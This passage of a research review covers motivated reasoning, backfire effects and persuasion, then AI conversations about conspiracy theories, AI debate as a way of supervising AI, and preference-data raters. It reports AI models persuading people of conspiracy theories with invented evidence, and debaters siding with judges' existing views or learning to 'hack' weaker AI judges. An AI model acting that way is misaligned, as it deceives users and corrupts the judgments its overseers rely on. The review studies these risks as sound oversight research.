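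The lack of a link with open-mindedness is especially discouraging for anyone hoping to choose unbiased judges with a personality test. A test of reflection would help select accurate judges, but those judges could still share a political slant.

### When ability helps less

Ability may also help less where false political claims are part of the mainstream news. Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, repeated Pennycook and Rand's first study with 991 Hungarians. They describe Hungary at that time as a country where pro-government outlets regularly ran disinformation campaigns. The headlines favored Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, criticized him, or were not political. The table shows how reflection scores correlated with people's ratings.

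| Measure | Government voters | Opposition voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy of congruent falsehoods | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Rated accuracy of incongruent falsehoods | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Discernment, congruent headlines | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Discernment, incongruent headlines | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Discernment, nonpolitical headlines | 0.22 | 0.31 |

On both sides, more reflective voters did not find falsehoods that suited their party more believable than less reflective voters did, so the results do not support the idea that people use their ability to defend their party. But reflection protected government voters much less when the news was political. The correlations between their reflection scores and their belief in political falsehoods were close to zero, although Faragó and colleagues describe analytic thinking as protection against disinformation for both groups.

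The more reflective of these voters were clearly better at judging nonpolitical headlines, so they could make use of reflection on other subjects. This fits Pennycook and Rand's concession that reflection may not help where partisan media have badly distorted what people know. But loyalty could produce the same pattern, and the study did not measure what voters already believed about each subject.

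The topic matters too. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a difficult news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and science, which included public health and conspiracy theories. The researchers used people's opinions on each topic, rather than their party loyalty, to work out which answers each person would welcome.

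People with more education or higher scores on a reasoning test did better, even on questions whose correct answers conflicted with their opinions. But with all topics combined, they were about as biased as other people. The effect of this bias was as large as the effect of raising both education and reasoning scores from very low to very high levels.

Cefala and colleagues found more bias than earlier researchers had found with easier news, and suggest that harder questions lead to more motivated reasoning. Some of this difference could come from their measure, which compares how often people were right when the correct answer was welcome and when it was unwelcome. Suppose a judge's congruence bias is always 0.8, with no overall tendency to say "true" or "false". On easy questions, with a d′ of 2, the judge is right 92% of the time when the correct answer is welcome and 73% when it isn't.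 On hard questions, with a d′ of 0.5, the figures are 74% and 44%. The gap grows from 19 points to 30 with the same bias.

Education generally helped, except on science. More educated people were no better at telling true science news from false, and their answers depended more on their opinions. They also tended to hold stronger opinions about science, which could reflect identity, as Cefala and colleagues suggest, or firmer priors. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) recommends that educators focus on basic science literacy and critical thinking instead of ideology. The quiz results suggest that general education may not be enough on subjects where educated people already have strong opinions.

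Participants then retook the quiz with an informative but sometimes wrong report about the correct answer to each question. They were less willing to change an answer that fit their opinions. People with higher reasoning scores generally made better use of the reports, but on science they were also more inclined to resist unwelcome ones. Some people responded less to the reports because they were overconfident about their first score.

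## Do arguments and evidence move judges who have a stake?

Arguments and evidence usually move judges who have a stake, but only slightly. When researchers randomly choose who sees an argument, people on both sides of the issue tend to shift toward its conclusion, even if they dislike the argument. The shift is rarely large enough to make the two sides agree, and in some experiments false arguments have moved people as far as true ones.

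Many psychologists and political scientists once thought that evidence against a person's view would often strengthen it, an effect called *backfire* or *backlash*. They also expected *polarization*, in which two sides move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) provide the best-known support for these expectations in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. For each study, students saw the result first, then the methods, some criticisms and the replies to them.

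The students rated, on scales from −8 to 8, how convincing each study was and how much their own views had changed. The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reproduces their average answers.

| Question | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found the opposite? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
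| How has your support for the death penalty changed after both studies? | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both sides reported becoming more extreme. However, when they had seen only a study's result, both reported moving towards it. Supporters said the finding against deterrence had lowered their support by 0.7, and opponents said the finding in favor had raised theirs by 0.4. After reading the methods and criticisms, they said the same studies had moved them towards their own side, by 0.7 for supporters and 0.9 for opponents. This fits Kunda's theory, since the criticisms gave students material to argue against the study they disliked.

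These figures come from students' own reports of how their views changed, as the researchers did not compare attitudes before and after. Someone who has just criticized an opposing study may feel surer of her view even if she would give the same answer as before. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) also found polarization when people reported how their attitudes to the death penalty had changed. But according to the appendix, none of the later replications that compared attitudes before and after found that the two sides had polarized. Some individuals may still polarize. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that real polarization happens but is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are neutral people forming a moderate opinion.

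The experiment also had no control group. Every student read the same mixture of evidence, so the changes they reported could have come from thinking about the death penalty for a while rather than from the evidence itself.

### Arguing back

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) dealt with the first problem by using the same six questions to measure students' attitudes before and after they rated arguments. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from real campaigners, such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers told students to be even-handed.

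Students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue rated arguments that matched their views as stronger. They also spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments that contradicted their views, using the extra time to argue back. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments, and nearly all their comments on the contradictory ones were critical.

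Taber and Lodge tested for polarization by estimating the ratio of the gap between students' attitudes after reading to the gap before. A ratio above 1 means that their attitudes moved apart. Among the third of students who knew most about politics, the ratio was 1.27 for affirmative action, so two students who began 10 points apart would end nearly 13 points apart. The ratio for gun control was 1.15, though chance could more easily explain that result. Students with weak views did not clearly polarize.

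This is better evidence than the self-reports from 1979. Random error in the first measurement would push the figure below 1, so it can't explain a figure above 1. But each group had only about 40 students, and again everyone read a balanced set of arguments.

People can polarize after hearing balanced arguments even if none of the arguments backfires. Suppose each welcome argument moves a supporter three points towards her own side and each unwelcome one moves her one point away from it. After one of each, she is two points more extreme. An opponent who responds in the same way ends up two points more extreme in the other direction. They have polarized, although every argument moved both of them towards the side it supported.

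### Giving people different evidence

Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomly giving people different evidence. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three experiments that did this.

One experiment updated the materials from the original 1979 experiment. Its participants, 686 according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, had firm views on the death penalty. Each read two invented studies, and each study found that the death penalty deters crime, found the opposite, or was inconclusive. As in the original experiment, 118 participants read one study from each side, and by their own account supporters and opponents again moved further apart.

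The comparison between randomly assigned groups gave a different result. Reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty itself by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Loyalty could explain this difference, but so could moral objections that opponents would hold even if executions deterred murder.

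In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and said what it should be. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one from each side.

| Videos | People who had wanted a low minimum wage | People who had wanted a high one |
|---|---|---|
| Two in favor of raising it | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two against raising it | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |

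People who wanted a high minimum wage moved more in both directions, so they were not simply dismissing the videos they disagreed with.

The remaining experiment surveyed a representative sample of 2,122 Americans soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Each person saw invented evidence that strict gun laws were associated with less gun violence, invented evidence that they were associated with more, or no evidence. Most effects were close to zero. In the clearest effect, evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favored them, the opposite of backfire.

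Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 average effects among supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved the other way. They also suggest that backlash might be more common in hostile disputes than among people quietly reading about research. Kim's finding that people became more dismissive when made to feel adversarial makes that somewhat more plausible.

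The most famous apparent case of backfire came from a 2010 study of corrections by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They reported that conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that backfired. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier draft of that paper, covering 36 issues, had found backfire only on the Iraq question.

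Partisans on both sides usually accepted corrections. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a clear effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 83% among conservatives and 96% among moderates.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that these results are typical. Opposed groups start from different opinions, but a given argument moves them in the same direction by similar amounts. A typical effect is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

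The strong form of the claim is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock readily admits is false. The weak form is that information does not move different groups in opposite directions.

In one of Coppock's own examples, "in parallel" is a fair description of the direction in which Republicans and Democrats moved, but a looser one of how far they moved. Some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing a flat tax, and others did not. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29. Democrats did not move away from the proposal, but in the online sample they moved only about half as far towards it as Republicans, and chance is unlikely to explain the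 whole difference.

Coppock also limits the claim to facts and arguments. News about which groups support a policy can push people in opposite directions. When Republicans in Congress back a bill, for instance, Republican voters usually like it more and Democrats like it less. A stake in the answer may therefore matter most when a message shows which side it comes from.

### Disliking an argument and still moving towards it

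Students in Taber and Lodge's experiments disliked arguments against their own views. Coppock thinks researchers have mistaken this dislike for a failure of persuasion. A person can call an argument poor and still become slightly less sure of her own view.

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured how 124 students rated arguments and how their opinions changed after reading them. They gave the students arguments for one policy, arguments against a second, and a mixture on a third, choosing the policies at random. Students rated arguments they agreed with as better. Yet on average their opinions moved towards whichever side they had read, and stayed about the same after the mixture.

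In the death penalty experiment, opponents also moved toward evidence they found unconvincing. Those who read one study from each side rated the study that found deterrence −1.5 on average for how convincing it was. But each additional study of that kind raised opponents' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points.

Under Bayes' rule, even weak evidence for a claim should raise a judge's belief in it. But two judges' beliefs can rise equally even if they give the same argument different weight. Suppose one judge gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and another gives it 20%, and both hear an argument in its favor. The first treats the argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and her belief rises by about 9 percentage points, to 89%. The second discounts it to 1.6, and his belief also rises by about 9 points, to 29%. He moves as far as she does because his belief started lower.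 Parallel shifts are therefore strong evidence against backfire, but they don't rule out a moderate double standard.

Small shifts also leave most verdicts unchanged. The side people started on mattered more than the evidence they read. Guess and Coppock's estimates imply that opponents of the death penalty who read two studies supporting deterrence would rate their belief in deterrence at about 3.2 out of 7, while supporters who read two studies against deterrence would still be at about 4.4.

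This helps explain a result from online debates that might seem to contradict Coppock. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied a website where readers vote on who won a debate. Voters' prior beliefs, as indicated by their political and religious ideology, predicted the winner better than the debaters' language did. If voters favor the debater they already agreed with, ideology will be the better predictor even when both sides' arguments move everyone equally. The comparison may also understate the role of language, because ideology is easy to record but the features of language that researchers can count may miss much of what makes an argument persuasive.

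### True and false arguments

Coppock compares how one argument affects different groups, so parallel persuasion is compatible with any truth advantage, including none. To test whether a case for the truth shifts people's views further than a case for a falsehood, researchers have to measure the effects of both.

Most of the experiments described so far cannot show whether truth persuades these judges better than falsehood. Guess and Coppock had participants read invented studies on both sides of the gun and death penalty debates, so none of the evidence was real. Wood and Porter tested accurate corrections but no equally polished false ones.

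Conversations with AI systems have made the comparison easier, because one model can argue either side. The first of these experiments tested only the true side, but on people with firm beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's own reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people hold their beliefs out of a psychological need that evidence can't change.

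In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with the model. In three of the studies, the researchers also allowed the model to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

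The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

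Neither unconstrained version of GPT-4o showed a detectable difference between the two directions. The newer models differed from one another, but all of them persuaded people of falsehoods except GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to try. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Participants could not easily check what the models told them. Fact-checks rated as false 41% of the claims Claude made in support of a conspiracy theory, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. A true claim normally has an advantage because there is better evidence for it, but a persuader who can make up evidence removes much of that advantage. In the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

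In the first study, true arguments produced large shifts more often than false ones did. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the position argued for, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. False arguments more often produced small shifts. A 40-point shift is much more likely to change a verdict, so truth may have had an advantage in verdicts that the averages don't show.

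It is uncertain whether committed people would respond in the same way. To take part, people had to rate their belief between 25 and 75 and give reasons both for believing the theory and for doubting it. Political identity did not reliably predict how much their beliefs changed, but few of them can have had much invested in a theory they were unsure of. The 2024 experiment did test committed believers, but only with accurate arguments, so neither experiment compared true with false arguments among people with a strong stake. A believer might accept a false argument for her theory as readily as an uncertain person does, but resist a true argument against it more. False arguments would then persuade believers more than true ones, even though the two moved uncertain people equally.

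### Limiting the persuader

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely less effective at arguing against them. Part of the reason is that in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. When Costello and colleagues excluded conversations where the model did not argue for the theory, arguing against the theories changed belief by only about 3 points more than arguing for them.

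Accurate claims can also mislead. Even with the accuracy rule, belief rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate supporting claims. For example, a model can mention that a government once lied about a secret program but leave out everything that makes the present theory unlikely, and checking each sentence for errors won't reveal the omission.

Answering the false case was more effective. In the first study, after an AI had argued for a theory, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. Participants had also just learned that the first model might have deceived them, which gave the correction an advantage over a rebuttal in an ordinary argument. But in the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a theory kept their new doubts after a similar second conversation.

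In that study, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Claude and Grok each raised the share of supportive posts by only about 9 points when they argued for the theory, and these increases could be due to chance.

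This reverses the pattern in the headline experiments, where truth affected sharing much less than it affected judgments of accuracy. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public when it might be false. The reversal also fits the inattention view, since these participants had just spent about ten minutes discussing whether the claim was true.

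## AI debates before judges with prior beliefs

In most of those conversations, an AI model argued only one side. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A person who can't tell whether an expert's answer is correct may still be able to tell which of two experts has the better argument.

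Developers could then train AI systems by rewarding whichever debater wins. This encourages truthfulness only if the truthful side usually wins. Proponents hope it will, because lying convincingly may be harder than refuting a lie. The debater with the false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can understand. For example, suppose one debater says that a 200-page contract lets a tenant leave early. If the contract forbids it, the other debater can quote the clause, and the judge only has to read one paragraph.

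Earlier tests mostly used questions about unfamiliar stories, so the judges had no stake in the answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Judges with prior beliefs are a harder test of debate than judges without them. A debate may expose the weak points of a false case, and so raise these judges' truth sensitivity, without reducing their congruence bias. A debater defending the answer a judge already believes may only have to give the judge a reason to keep believing it.

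### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with opposing views about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, split evenly between mainstream and skeptical views on matters such as vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

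For each claim, judges first said whether it was true and how confident they were. They then either followed a debate or took part in a *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite relevant sources. Both formats lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions before giving a final answer. The table shows how often judges were right in the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

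| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while for skeptical judges the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The difference was larger for mainstream judges almost entirely because consultancy made them less accurate.

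The effect of consultancy also depended on whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. Overall accuracy rose only slightly when they agreed, from 60.0% to 61.3%, and fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when they disagreed. In those disagreements, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, while skeptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.4%.

The next table shows how often judges ended up accepting the consultant's answer.

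| The consultant's answer | All judges | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the judge already agreed | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| False, and the judge already agreed | 81.1% | 90.7% | 72.3% |
| True, but the judge had disagreed | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| False, but the judge had disagreed | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |

Judges gave up their first answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist the consultant. Many judges were too willing to change their minds, since a consultant with a false answer talked them out of a correct one about half the time. Skeptical judges gave in to these consultants less often than mainstream judges did. People who doubt official accounts may also doubt a confident AI adviser, though the study did not test this.

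The two middle rows show a small reversal, with judges accepting false answers they already agreed with more often (81.1%) than true answers they had disagreed with (74.7%). The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both rows cover claims that judges had first got wrong, and the consultant's side was random. But the difference comes entirely from the mainstream judges, and it could easily be due to chance because each row covers fewer than 100 sessions.

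### When the true side wins a debate

The published percentages also show that debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from protecting correct answers. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 15% of the time after a debate and 31% of the time after a consultancy, probably because a judge who heard a persuasive false argument in a debate also heard a reply to it. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 45% of the time after a debate and 46% of the time after a consultancy.

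The debater with the true answer therefore won 85% of debates when the judge already agreed, but only 45% when the judge initially disagreed.

Among judges who started with the wrong answer, the true side won less often when the judge was more confident. It won 62% of debates when the judge's confidence was at most 40 out of 100, 50% when it was between 40 and 70, and 33% when it was above 70. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern even for judges with no stake in the answer.

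Judges can move towards the truth without changing their verdicts, so Rahman and colleagues also combined each judge's answer and confidence into a single score. The score rises when a judge becomes surer of a correct answer or less sure of a wrong one. Debate raised it by about 15 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Consultancy lowered it by about 13 points among mainstream judges, and its effect on skeptical judges was unclear.

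Judges were still overconfident after debates. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, but someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was for COVID-19, so debate helped less with climate change.

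It is unclear how much these judges cared which answer was correct. Before hearing any arguments, the mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and the skeptical judges about 61%, so their general views had little effect on their accuracy. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks can't tell from that belief whether the claim is true, and has little reason to prefer either answer. The study therefore shows that debate helps people with different outlooks, but it is a weak test of whether debate helps people who badly want a particular answer.

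Rahman and colleagues recruited people who already held mainstream or skeptical views, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted AI. Their test of whether the advantage of debate over consultancy differed between the groups was inconclusive.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

A second study used claims more directly tied to judges' prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. They selected judges so that about half had a correct general belief about the topic and half had a mistaken one.

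One topic was supersonic aircraft. The true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed is likely to believe the false statement, while someone who knows they did is more likely to choose the true one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements without knowing what the judge believed. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

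The study analyzed 507 human judgments, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. The table shows how often people chose the true statement.

| Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
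| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the first row is the main result, and it was larger than chance would readily explain. But it probably overstates how much debate helps, because that group started below 50%, while every other group started slightly above it. If some judges were guessing, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% when they answered again, even if they learned nothing from the debate. With roughly 90 judges, the final 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing.

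The next two groups also answered again immediately after reading a debate, before any discussion. The average gain across all three groups was about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate and still suggests that debate helps people with mistaken beliefs. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

Judges in the fourth group answered a different but related question, which tested whether people had revised their general belief or only their answer to one question. After the debate about US policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, nearly the same as for judges who answered about the claim they had seen debated. That suggests that what judges learned from the debate carried over to related questions, but the result could be due to chance.

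As in the COVID-19 study, judges who were less sure at the start seemed to gain more, though here the difference was only about 4 points and inconclusive. Confidence after the debate was a better guide to which verdicts were right. Judges who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Someone using their verdicts to supervise an AI system could therefore set aside the less confident ones, but would have fewer verdicts to use.

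Carro and colleagues also calculated what groups would have decided if they had voted after the debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. Part of the gain comes from combining votes, since a majority of three judges who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes will be right about 65% of the time.

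These judges had priors, but probably few had much of a stake in the history of supersonic aircraft. The results fit the earlier finding that people can correct even confident errors about general knowledge. They are much weaker evidence of how a committed partisan would judge a debate about crime under the other party's president.

To test that, researchers could randomly give judges a stake before they read a debate, as in the mock lawsuit. If debate reduced the gap between the two sides' verdicts, that would be evidence that debate can overcome a stake as well as a prior.

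Another reason for caution about the exact figures is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in these subjects checked them.

### AI judges with induced beliefs

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers may want AI models to judge debates instead. A weaker model that developers trust could supervise a stronger one. Researchers can also assign an AI judge a belief at random and then run the same debate again with the opposite belief, which they can't do with people.

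Carro and colleagues usually gave the judge a prior belief through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The prompt told the judge to answer from the point of view of someone with either a true or a false belief about the topic. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy.

| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
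|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

After the same debate, judges with true beliefs became slightly more accurate and judges with false beliefs became less accurate. After a consultancy, both groups' accuracy moved towards 50%. The consultant often argued against a judge's assigned belief, with no opponent to respond. A debate always included arguments for that belief too, which may have made it easier to keep.

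Debate also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy when it had a false belief, from 16.7% to 5.6%. But it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, though it still chose the false statement about four times out of five.

Carro and colleagues also tested three small models with downloadable weights, using other ways of inducing beliefs, including giving the judge a detailed demographic profile and directly altering the model's internal activity. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three.

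These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs. The prompt told judges to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false answer might have found the arguments weak, or it might have been keeping to its assigned role. An instruction to hold a view also differs from having a prior based on evidence or a stake in the answer.

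Debate did not reliably help AI judges without an assigned belief either. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, one of the small models, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change an existing belief. In the science-fiction tests, judges could learn about the story only from the debaters. Here, the AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn, and the false case could still mislead them. People may have gained more than most of the AI judges because they were less familiar with the topics.

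Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. In debates, these judges were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. But the profiles did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts closer to people's, since it agreed with the human judge 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one. The profiled judges, though more accurate, are a poor guide to how real people with the same beliefs would respond.

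### Panels of AI judges

Using several AI judges might help if they could correct one another. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three or seven judges, giving true beliefs to some members and false beliefs to the rest. One group always outnumbered the other by one. After reading a debate, panel members discussed it for three rounds and gave a final answer.

Every judge in one set of panels was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, while the judges in the other set were a mix of up to five models with different demographic profiles. The table shows how often a judge who was in the minority after the debate switched sides during the discussion.

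| Panel | Minority judges who were right | Minority judges who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges with the correct answer yielded more often than judges with the wrong one in the uniform panels, but less often in the varied panels. The difference between uniform and varied panels was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

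Discussion mostly made judges conform to the majority. In uniform panels of three that did not have to agree, 25% of minority judges switched, compared with 8% of majority judges. Since the majority was wrong about as often as it was right, conformity alone should have little effect on accuracy. The effect depended on which minorities held out. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

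Requiring uniform panels of three judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had true beliefs. Those panels were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% afterwards, so a single mistaken judge sometimes persuaded two correct ones.

Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the uniform panels, the truth seemed to have no advantage in discussion. But they also suggest that the judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more stubbornly. The panels also differed from debates because their members were trying to reach a good answer together and had no reward for winning.

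The experiment also does not show why variety helped. The varied panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and demographic profiles, and either could explain the improvement. Copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one copy will often mislead the rest. Adding more copies does little to fix this, and panels of seven were not clearly more accurate than panels of three.

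### Debaters who side with the judge

The debaters discussed so far were assigned their answers. Debaters who can choose may pick the answer the judge already favors. Carro's team tested this in *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using questions without a settled answer. They first recorded which position a model preferred, then told it about a judge whose outlook conflicted with that position. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, but they argued more persuasively for positions they had originally preferred.

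The COVID-19 debates show how training could encourage debaters to agree with the judge rather than tell the truth. Judges kept their first answer in 74% of those debates and ended up with the correct answer in 70%. With the same outcomes, a debater who always defended the judge's first answer would have won 74% of the time, and one who always defended the truth would have won 70%. Rewarding wins would therefore push debaters slightly towards defending the judge's first answer.

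Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's other weaknesses, which researchers call *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems in an earlier experiment, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Another experiment found that training with debate reduced judge hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Neither result shows what would happen with human judges who cared about the answer.

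Assigning sides at random prevents debaters from choosing the answer the judge already favors, and hiding the judge's views makes it harder to tailor arguments to them. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, letting debaters see the judge's profile did not reduce accuracy, which was 78.5% when they could see it and 77.3% when they could not. Those debaters had fixed sides and both could adapt to the judge, so the benefit to the true side may have offset any benefit to the false one.

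## Raters with a stake in human preference data

Developers already train AI assistants on preference data, which records raters' choices between answers. These choices are a simpler kind of verdict than a debate produces. A rater who wants a particular answer to be right might choose it even though it is false, and the assistant could then learn to produce more answers like it.

Raters in the public data tend to favor answers that agree with the user, but usually only slightly and often because the user was right. The bias could be larger on the small share of questions where raters care about the answer, and balancing the raters politically would not necessarily remove it.

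### How a choice becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. A developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers. Only the raters check the facts in this process, so if most of them had preferred "Jacob Zuma", that answer would have earned the higher score.

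### Who the raters are

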